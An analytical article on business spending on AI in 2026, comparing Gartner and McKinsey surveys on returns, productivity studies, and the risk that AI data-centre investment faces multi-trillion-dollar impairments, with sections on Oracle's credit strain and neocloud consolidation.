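Judging by Gartner's later figures, business spending on AI software and services is on course to grow about as fast in 2026 as the company forecast in January. It then expected spending to grow by 34% on AI services and 60% on AI software. Comparing its November figures for 2026, reported by IT之家, with its May estimates for 2025 gives growth of 32% and 62%. The November figures are still forecasts, and Gartner may have changed its 2025 estimates since May.

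Technology executives planned for a little less growth than Gartner forecast. In October 2025 Gartner (2025) reported that the executives it surveyed expected their AI investments to grow by more than 35%, in what it called a "very constrained" budget environment. Gartner's January figures for software and services together imply growth of 44%. The two numbers aren't quite comparable, since Gartner's forecast probably includes some existing software relabelled as AI.

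In May Lovelock went further and predicted that businesses were about to start spending heavily, making 2026 "the inflection year". He didn't define the term, but if he meant that business spending would speed up, his forecast that month only weakly supported it. Spending outside infrastructure was expected to rise by $375 billion in 2026 and $439 billion in 2027, but its growth rate was expected to fall from 47% to 38%.

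Gartner's later revisions don't show businesses catching up with technology companies either. Between May and November it raised its 2026 forecast for spending outside infrastructure from $1,164 billion to $1,183 billion. Without the new category of agents and assistants, which includes products for consumers, that forecast fell by $11 billion. Infrastructure's share of total spending rose from 55% to 57%, when it would have fallen if businesses were catching up.

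AI developers' revenues look more like a sign of a turning point. Anthropic's revenue grew several times over in 2026, and most of it came from customers that each spent at least $100,000. McKinsey's survey suggests that large companies account for much of the change. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share who reported scaling AI agents, meaning that they had moved beyond trials, rose from 27% to 40% in a year. At smaller organisations it stayed at 22%. Some businesses clearly started using much more AI in 2026, but neither Gartner's forecast nor McKinsey's survey shows a change across businesses in general.

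### What executives report about returns

McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026, and weighted the answers by each country's share of world GDP. Tinkoff and colleagues reported that 37% attributed at least some of their organisation's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes, a common measure of profit) to AI, compared with 39% in McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025* (2025). With samples of this size, a difference of two percentage points could easily be chance, so the surveys don't show a clear change.

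Gartner's own surveys measure other kinds of success. *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes to AI* (Gibson, 2026) covers a survey of chief information officers (CIOs), the executives in charge of a company's technology. *AI is key to growth, but CEOs struggle to demonstrate financial returns* (Gibson, 2026) covers a survey of chief executives. Gartner (2026) also surveyed leaders of various business functions at organisations with revenue of at least $50 million. The table compares the main results, with IT infrastructure managers in the last row.

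| Survey | When | Respondents | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| McKinsey | May to June 2026 | 1,719 | AI has added at least something to earnings | 37% |
| Gartner, CIOs and technology executives | May to July 2026 | 2,002 | AI has brought "significant or transformational" value | 13% |
| Gartner, chief executives and senior executives | April to May 2026 | 203 | They struggle to demonstrate financial returns from AI | 44% |
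| Gartner, functional leaders | January to April 2026 | 1,303 | The organisation has scaled AI across several units or puts AI first | 22% |
| Gartner, IT infrastructure managers | November to December 2025 | 782 | Share of AI uses that fully succeed and meet expectations for returns | 28% |

Much of the difference comes from how much success each survey question required. Gartner's lowest figure in 2026 was 3%, the share of organisations that had achieved their "desired cost savings" through productivity gains (Kelly, 2026, *‘Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point’*). A company that hoped to save $10 million and saved $4 million would not count towards that 3%, but it could still be among McKinsey's 37%. Similarly, the infrastructure managers said that 20% of their AI uses failed outright, which leaves about half that neither failed outright nor fully succeeded.

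Adoption figures also depend on definitions. McKinsey found that 44% of respondents at organisations using AI said it was scaling across the enterprise, twice Gartner's 22%. TechInformed pointed out that the two surveys use different populations and define scaling differently.

Some businesses in the surveys did report gains from AI. McKinsey found that about four in ten respondents whose organisations used AI in supply chain management said it had cut costs there in the past year, mostly by 10% or less. Respondents most often credited AI with raising revenue in marketing and sales. But the gains were very uneven. Only about 6% of McKinsey's respondents attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI and also called its value significant. According to TechInformed, the accounting firm PwC analysed 1,217 organisations and found that the top fifth captured 74% of the returns from AI.

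Gartner reported that high performers had positive returns on 81% of their AI initiatives, but it defined high performers partly as companies that regularly cut back or stop projects that do badly. A company that cancels its failures will have a better record among its remaining projects, even if its AI is no better than anyone else's.

### What studies of output show

Executives' opinions of AI can differ from its actual effect, since people can misjudge even their own work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues had 16 experienced programmers do a total of 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each task. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed that it had made them about 20% faster.

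This was a small trial in which the programmers already knew the code well, so AI had less to add. But it is a reason to be careful with McKinsey's finding that 80% of people who use AI at work say it has improved their productivity.

A much larger study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), found that access to an AI assistant raised the number of problems customer-support workers resolved per hour by 15% on average. The study used records from 5,172 workers at a company that introduced the assistant gradually, so it could compare workers who had the assistant with those who didn't have it yet. Less experienced workers improved most, while the best and most experienced became slightly faster but did slightly worse work.

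Both studies tested older AI tools, so neither result is a good guide to what a company could get from AI at the end of 2026. The customer-support assistant used a model from the GPT-3 family, which came out before ChatGPT, and the programmers used tools from early 2025.

The executive surveys lag too, though by less. In May and June 2026, McKinsey asked about costs and revenue over the previous 12 months. Anthropic's revenue rose steeply in the second and third quarters, so much of the heaviest use came during or after the survey. The next surveys could well show better results. But the share of respondents who saw an effect on earnings didn't rise between McKinsey's 2025 and 2026 surveys, even though AI models improved a great deal in that time.

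### Why saved time may not reach earnings

If an analyst uses AI to write a report in three hours instead of four, the company still pays the same salary, and now it pays for the AI too. Its earnings rise only if the analyst uses the extra hour for something that brings in money, or if the company can manage with fewer analysts.

Few companies have cut staff so far. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce over the next year. A year later, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 14% reported a reduction. Some companies may be using the time they save to do better work or serve customers faster, which has value but is hard to see in their accounts.

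Companies also tend to aim for small improvements. Lovelock said in May that they preferred "tactical AI initiatives" to disruptive change, and that this made it harder to prove AI's value. Finance departments show the same preference. In a March survey of 204 finance leaders, Gartner (2026) found that 45% of AI investments in finance leaned towards productivity and 20% towards better decisions.

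Gartner and McKinsey both recommend that companies redesign their work around AI, and both sell advice on how to do it. Nearly three quarters of the high performers in McKinsey's survey had fundamentally redesigned how some of their work is done, compared with a quarter of other respondents. The redesign may have helped, but the survey had only 92 high performers, and companies that were already earning money from AI may have been more willing to reorganise around it.

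### Why disappointed businesses keep spending

Most companies plan to keep spending on AI despite their disappointment. In Gartner's survey of functional leaders, 85% planned to increase AI spending in 2026, after spending an average of 12% of their budgets on it in 2025. McKinsey found that 60% of respondents expected their organisations to invest more over the next year. Some of these companies must expect better results later, and others probably worry about falling behind competitors.

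Higher costs are another reason. About half of the CIOs in Gartner's survey expected AI to increase the total cost of owning technology, and Kelly reported that more than a third of AI projects had gone over budget. If a company budgets $1 million for consultants and software but pays $1.4 million, the extra $400,000 counts towards Gartner's total even if the project fails. But costs can also hold spending back, and one in five of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

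Many companies also lack guidelines for when to stop AI projects. Gibson reported that only 31% of CIOs had them for trials, and only 17% had them for abandoning low-value AI already in use.

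## Will the infrastructure earn back its cost?

Some of the infrastructure probably won't earn back its cost if companies build as much as they now plan to. On 14 October, Gartner (2026) warned that companies might have to record impairments on more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure by the end of 2030. An impairment is an accounting loss recorded when an asset can no longer earn back its value on a company's books. Gartner estimates that data centre owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 and will get at most $3.6 trillion. Oracle's finances already show how such a shortfall could hurt a company. The size of the shortfall is much less certain, because Gartner seems to give owners only until 2030 to recover the cost of machines that will still be running afterwards.

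### Gartner's analysis

*$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (Gibson, 2026) reported these figures from the release. The shortfall is the difference between the two revenue figures.

| Figure | Amount | Period |
|---|---:|---|
| AI providers' spending on infrastructure | nearly $1 trillion | 2026 |
| Their further spending | $6 trillion | 2027 to 2030 |
| Revenue that data centre owners would need | $8.5 trillion | Through 2030 |
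| Revenue that Gartner expects, at most | $3.6 trillion | Through 2030 |
| Shortfall | at least $4.9 trillion | Through 2030 |
| Assets exposed to impairment | more than $3.5 trillion | By the end of 2030 |
| Assets exposed to impairment | more than $4 trillion | Through 2032 |

The $8.5 trillion would cover announced capital spending, financing costs and a 12% return on invested capital. Will Sommer, the Gartner analyst who presented the findings, called 12% the "hurdle rate", meaning the lowest return investors would accept. If spending continues on its present course, Gartner doesn't expect owners to reach that return before the end of 2032.

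Dina (2026) reports in *Gartner warns $3.5tn of AI infrastructure spending is at write-down risk* that Lovelock, the main spokesperson for Gartner's spending forecast, wrote the research with Sommer and Mark McDonald. Gartner's record forecast and its gloomiest warning therefore come partly from the same person. The two are consistent, because companies can spend heavily on infrastructure that loses money.

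The warning applies if AI providers "continue their current pace of capital spending", which would mean spending more each year. Spending $6 trillion over four years averages $1.5 trillion a year, 50% more than in 2026. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reports from the client study that annual spending would approach $2 trillion by 2030. If companies cut their plans, they will have fewer assets to write down, so the $3.5 trillion is the amount at risk under those plans, not a forecast of losses.

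### What one data centre has to earn

Return on invested capital is the yearly profit from an investment divided by the money tied up in it. A company that has $1 billion tied up in a data centre and makes $120 million a year after all costs earns a 12% return. Those costs include depreciation, which spreads the price of the equipment over the years the company expects to use it.

Suppose the data centre costs $1 billion to build, and electricity, staff and repairs cost another $100 million a year. Assume for simplicity that everything in it has to be replaced when the chips do. If the chips last five years, depreciation is $200 million a year, and the company needs revenue of $300 million a year to get its money back. To also earn a 12% annual return on the money it hasn't yet recovered, it needs $377 million a year.

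The formula for equal yearly revenue is running costs + price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ), where r is the return and n is the life of the chips in years. The table gives the revenue needed each year, in millions of dollars.

| Life of the chips | No return | 6% return | 12% return |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 years | 433 | 474 | 516 |
| 4 years | 350 | 389 | 429 |
| 5 years | 300 | 337 | 377 |
| 6 years | 267 | 303 | 343 |

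The required revenue depends more on how long the chips last than on the rate of return. Doubling the return from 6% to 12% on five-year chips raises the required revenue by 12%, while cutting the chips' life to three years raises it by 37%.

The useful life of an AI chip depends partly on rental prices. A GPU may run for many years, but once a newer one does far more work for the same electricity, customers will pay less to rent the old one. Companies disagree about how fast this happens. In 2025 Amazon cut the life it assumes for some of its servers from six years to five because AI was speeding up technical change, while Meta lengthened its own estimate to five and a half. Gartner's release calls the assets "rapidly depreciating" but doesn't give their expected lifetime, the number that most affects whether they earn back their cost.

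Now suppose the $1 billion data centre, with five-year chips, is two years old and on the company's books at $600 million. Rents have fallen, and the company expects only $150 million a year after running costs for the remaining three years, or $450 million in all. That is less than $600 million, so the company has to write the data centre down to its market value. A buyer who wanted a 12% return would pay about $360 million, which makes the loss $240 million. Recording the loss uses no cash, because the company spent the money two years earlier.

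If the company expected $210 million a year instead, it would recover $630 million and record no impairment, even though it needed $277 million a year after running costs to earn 12%. Under American accounting rules, a company writes down an asset only if its carrying value exceeds the total cash the company expects from it, with no allowance for a return. Data centre owners could therefore miss Gartner's 12% by a wide margin without recording an impairment. This is one reason the assets at risk come to less than the $4.9 trillion shortfall.

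### Why AI customers' money doesn't reach data centre owners

Data centre owners could fail to recover their costs even if customers spend heavily on AI, because most of the money goes to other companies. Sommer said that most AI-native providers were "asset-light", meaning they own little infrastructure, and that companies with significant infrastructure would earn less than half of AI revenue.

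An insurer might pay a consultancy $1 million to connect a language model to its claims records. Most of the fee would cover the consultants' time, and perhaps $50,000 would go to rented computing. Gartner would count the whole $1 million as spending on AI services, which make up nearly half of the non-infrastructure spending in its 2026 forecast. A model developer spends a much larger share of its revenue on computing. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses were 57% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

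According to Hong, Gartner estimated that, on average, no more than 30% of AI revenue would be "booked against" the capital investments behind it. Hong also gives total revenue from AI software, services and consumer products as $4.4 trillion "by 2030". At first, this seems hard to reconcile with the $3.6 trillion, because if $4.4 trillion were the sum for all the years through 2030, 30% of it would be only $1.3 trillion.

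The $4.4 trillion is almost certainly revenue for 2030 alone. The November figures that IT之家 printed put spending outside infrastructure at $1.18 trillion in 2026 and $1.65 trillion in 2027, or $2.8 trillion together. If $4.4 trillion were the total for 2026 to 2030, the last three years combined would bring in less than 2027. If revenue grows steadily from $1.18 trillion in 2026 to $4.4 trillion in 2030, the five-year total is about $12.7 trillion. Thirty per cent of that is $3.8 trillion, close to Gartner's $3.6 trillion.

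Gartner's revenue forecast isn't pessimistic, because spending on AI software and services would have to nearly quadruple in four years to reach it. Gartner also appears to count the full price of much software that only includes AI features, so vendors would have earned some of this revenue without AI and already need it to cover other costs.

The consultancy Bain reached a similar conclusion in September. It estimated that infrastructure spending might rise to $1.5 trillion a year by 2031, and that paying for it would take more than $6 trillion a year in AI services revenue, according to *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030* (Cooter, 2026). Bain's revenue figure looks far larger than Gartner's because it covers everything customers pay in a year. If 30% of $6 trillion reached the infrastructure's owners, they would take in $1.8 trillion, a little more than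 they spent.

Hart (2026) reported in *AI Infrastructure Faces $3.5T Impairment by 2030* that Bain expected existing kinds of AI service to bring in only $1.8 trillion. The other $4.2 trillion would have to come from products not yet developed, such as autonomous machines and advanced drug discovery. Bain and Gartner probably define AI services differently, but Bain seems much more pessimistic about what customers will pay.

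### The $1 trillion and the $1.56 trillion

Gartner estimates 2026 infrastructure spending at nearly $1 trillion in its impairment analysis and at $1,563 billion in the November edition of its spending forecast. The smaller figure covers what AI providers spend on their own infrastructure, while the larger covers sales in a product category that includes phones and PCs, which would not be expected to earn data centre revenue.

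Subtracting $538 billion for phones and PCs and $42 billion for rented capacity leaves $983 billion, which matches Gartner's "nearly $1 trillion" partly by coincidence. The device figure dates from September 2025, and the $983 billion includes many chips twice, whereas an AI provider pays for each chip once. Gartner's $1 trillion therefore probably includes items that its spending forecast leaves out, such as buildings and power equipment. That would also be consistent with the accounts of the four largest hyperscalers, whose planned capital expenditure of about $740 billion includes both.

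The November edition makes the impairment warning look more serious. Gartner forecast in it that spending on AI-optimised servers would rise by 81% in 2027. If AI providers' capital spending rose as fast, it would reach about $1.8 trillion that year, near the level that the October study expected for 2030. Part of that rise would come from more expensive memory, which increases the amount owners have to recover but not the computing power they can sell. Gartner's forecast for 2027 spending outside infrastructure was only $64 billion higher than in January.

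### The 2030 deadline

Gartner hasn't published how it reached $8.5 trillion, but the public figures suggest a method. Suppose AI providers spend $1 trillion in 2026 and $200 billion more each year, reaching $1.8 trillion in 2030, for a total of $7 trillion, the same as Gartner's. If they depreciate everything evenly over five years, a 12% return on the undepreciated part comes to about $1.3 trillion over the period. Earning that return and recovering the full $7 trillion would take about $8.3 trillion, and financing costs could account for the remaining $0.2 trillion.

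If Gartner calculated it this way, the test is harsh because it requires a data centre that opens in December 2030 to have paid for itself by the end of that month. On the same assumptions, owners would still have about $3.9 trillion of undepreciated equipment at the end of 2030. Much of the missing revenue could arrive over the rest of that equipment's life, and the buildings would keep earning for even longer.

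The $3.5 trillion loss also looks more like an upper limit than an estimate. If owners recorded all of it at the end of 2030, they would be writing off about nine tenths of that $3.9 trillion, which could happen only if nearly all the equipment had become worthless.

Owners may also need more than $8.5 trillion, because Gartner's description of that figure doesn't mention electricity or staff and the figure may exclude those costs. A later deadline helps only if owners stop adding to the amount they must earn back, since Gartner expects the assets at risk to grow to more than $4 trillion by 2032 if spending continues on its current path.

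### Reasons to expect a better result

AI revenue could grow much faster than Gartner expects. To close the gap by 2030, the revenue reaching data centre owners would have to be 2.4 times the forecast. That is a large increase, but Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was seven times its revenue for all of 2025. Such growth can also stop suddenly. OpenAI's annualised revenue was no higher at the end of November than two months earlier.

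Customers have also signed contracts for much of the new capacity. Citi put the hyperscalers' combined backlog at about $1.7 trillion in mid-2026. It had grown by 151% in a year, according to Software Strategies Blog. The backlog equals nearly half of the $3.6 trillion that Gartner expects through 2030, although some of it is for ordinary cloud services. A contract protects the owner if rents fall, as long as the customer can still pay.

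Computing capacity was scarce in 2026, as Anthropic's $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity in the third quarter showed. When capacity is scarce, customers will rent old chips as well as new ones, which lengthens the chips' useful life and lowers the revenue an owner needs each year to recover their cost. Nvidia's data centre sales, up 117% in its second fiscal quarter, are weaker evidence that the spending will pay off, because they show that data centre owners want chips but are little guide to whether anyone will pay to use them in 2029.

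Perhaps the best objection to the calculation is that hyperscalers also use AI in businesses that don't sell it. Meta plans capital expenditure of up to $145 billion in 2026 and makes nearly all its money from advertising. If Meta uses its servers to choose advertisements better and advertisers pay more as a result, the extra income is a return on the servers, but Gartner probably doesn't count it as "enterprise and consumer AI revenue". This benefit is hard to measure because nobody outside Meta can see what its advertising would have earned with fewer GPUs.

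Gartner accepts the related point that hyperscalers have other income that "could plausibly sustain AI investments for years". Their credit ratings support this. *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (Quirke, 2026) lists Microsoft at AAA, the top rating, Alphabet at AA+ and Amazon at AA. In May, the rating agency S&P estimated that Alphabet could add $180 billion of net debt before it risked a downgrade, The Stack reported. These companies could survive a bad investment, which makes a collapse less likely but doesn't mean the infrastructure will earn back its cost.

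### Oracle

Oracle, a software company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres for AI developers, shows the clearest strain. On 9 July S&P cut its credit rating from BBB to BBB-, with a stable outlook, according to Bolsamania's *S&P deja a Oracle a un solo escalón del bono basura* (2026). BBB- is the lowest investment-grade rating. Debt rated below it is called junk, and borrowers usually pay much higher interest on it.

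Oracle has to pay for data centres long before they bring in cash. *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company spent nearly $24 billion more than its operations brought in during the financial year to May 2026, and that it had $117 billion of bonds outstanding. S&P expected the cash deficit to grow to about $42 billion the next year, nearly double its earlier forecast. The rating agency admitted that it had "continually underestimated" how much Oracle's AI business would need for investment and leases.

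Oracle's backlog is a weakness because so much of it comes from one customer, whereas backlogs elsewhere reassure investors. *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026) put OpenAI's share at about 45% of Oracle's $664 billion. That is roughly $300 billion, or six years of OpenAI's revenue at its November rate. S&P warned that demand could reverse if AI developers couldn't raise more money or stopped subsidising their customers. If that happened, Oracle would still owe rent on its buildings.

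Kevin Koharki, an accounting professor at Purdue University, thinks even BBB- is too generous. In *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call* (2026), he points out that S&P expects Oracle's debt to rise by 412% from 2022 to 2028 but its interest costs by only 271%, which would require Oracle's interest rates to fall as it becomes a riskier borrower. Timing may explain some of the gap, since a company that borrows late in a year pays little interest on the new debt until the next. But S&P also had to raise its forecast of Oracle's 2027 capital expenditure from $60 billion to $95 billion after talking to the company, so its numbers have not been a stable basis for a rating.

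S&P had defended the rating in July by arguing, in effect, that it was too early to judge. On a call about the downgrade, it said Oracle should be "harvesting cash flow" in years three, four and five of its contracts. The same argument about time applies to Gartner's 2030 deadline, and it has the same weakness. In the worked example, a data centre whose chips last only three years has no cash flow to collect in years four and five.

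Lenders became more worried during the autumn. According to Dubitsky, insuring Oracle's debt against default with a credit default swap cost around 3% of the insured amount per year on 12 November, up from under 0.6% twelve months earlier. An $18 billion loan for an Oracle data centre in New Mexico reportedly traded at 90 cents on the dollar. Dubitsky has warned since December 2025 that Oracle was at risk of falling to a junk credit rating, so the choice of evidence is not neutral.

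东方财富网's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026) reported that on 2 November Moody's confirmed Oracle's Baa2 rating, one step above S&P's, with a negative outlook, and gave the same rating to $10 billion of notes that Oracle planned to sell. S&P described Oracle and SpaceX as outliers among investment-grade companies, so Oracle's troubles are good evidence about builders that depend on debt and a few customers, but not about Microsoft.

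### Neoclouds

Gartner expects neoclouds to be among the companies hit hardest. They have no large older business to cover their costs while they wait for customers. Gartner predicts that by 2030, cost pressure and the lack of a distinctive business model will force more than 80% of them to "cease independent operations".

Hart shortened this to "cease operations", which is a different prediction. A neocloud bought by a hyperscaler loses its independence, but its data centres may run as before, and its shareholders could do well from the sale. Gartner is therefore predicting how many companies will remain, which doesn't imply that 80% of their computing capacity will be shut down or written off.

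Gartner supports the prediction with its forecast for AI-optimised IaaS, the capacity that neoclouds rent out. It expects this market to grow from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030. If growth is steady, revenue over the four years would total about $460 billion, less than 8% of the $6 trillion that AI providers are expected to invest. The comparison exaggerates the problem, since hyperscalers use much of their capacity for their own products. But Sommer said growth would be too slow for most providers to recover their investments before the current generation of chips is replaced.

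This is a weak basis for such an exact prediction. Anthropic's commitments alone for the 12 months after September 2026 exceed Gartner's worldwide IaaS forecast for 2027. If that forecast is too low, or leaves out such contracts, neoclouds will have more revenue to compete for than Gartner suggests. They may still lose their independence, because a neocloud that borrows at junk rates has to earn more from the same chips than Microsoft does, as the 6% and 12% columns in the worked example show.

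### Is it a bubble?

A bubble forms when investors pay far more for something than its future earnings can justify. Sommer argued in October 2025 that AI agents were not in a bubble. Gartner (2025) said then that the supply of agent products far exceeded demand and that a "market correction" was coming, in which companies with plenty of capital would buy weaker ones. Sommer said this correction was a regular part of a product's life and that the underlying product was sound. But according to IT Brief New Zealand, Sommer added that a speculative bubble could still form if investment no longer reflected what agents could deliver.

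A year later, Gartner estimated a $4.9 trillion shortfall, which was close to that situation, at least for data centres. Sommer attributed it to too many companies pursuing the same plan, telling Bloomberg in a remark Dina quoted, "All of them want to be the full-stack. They can't all be." A full-stack company owns everything from the data centre to the finished product, so it keeps the revenue that would otherwise go to asset-light firms. Each company's plan may make sense if it wins, but together the plans need more customers than Gartner expects to exist.

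Some investors see the way companies borrow as a warning sign. By late 2025 Meta had raised $27 billion through bonds that stayed off its balance sheet, at an interest rate one percentage point higher than on ordinary debt. Rajiv Jain of the investment firm GQG Partners said such arrangements appear near the end of a boom. Strategists at JPMorgan Chase estimated that borrowed money would pay for up to $7 trillion of AI spending. Gartner expects AI providers to invest that much from 2026 to 2030, though JPMorgan's estimate may cover a longer period.

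EconoTimes' *Gartner Sees at Least $4.9 Trillion Gap in AI Revenue* (2026) reported that even Elon Musk, one of the infrastructure's builders, had warned of "stranded compute". His company SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic.

Much of the dispute is about who would bear the loss. If Microsoft wrote down a tenth of its data centres, its shareholders would lose money, but its customers might not notice. If lenders stopped financing Oracle or the neoclouds, AI developers could lose capacity they were counting on. In the study Hong quoted, Gartner advises companies that own no infrastructure to prepare for unstable prices, discontinued models and fewer suppliers.
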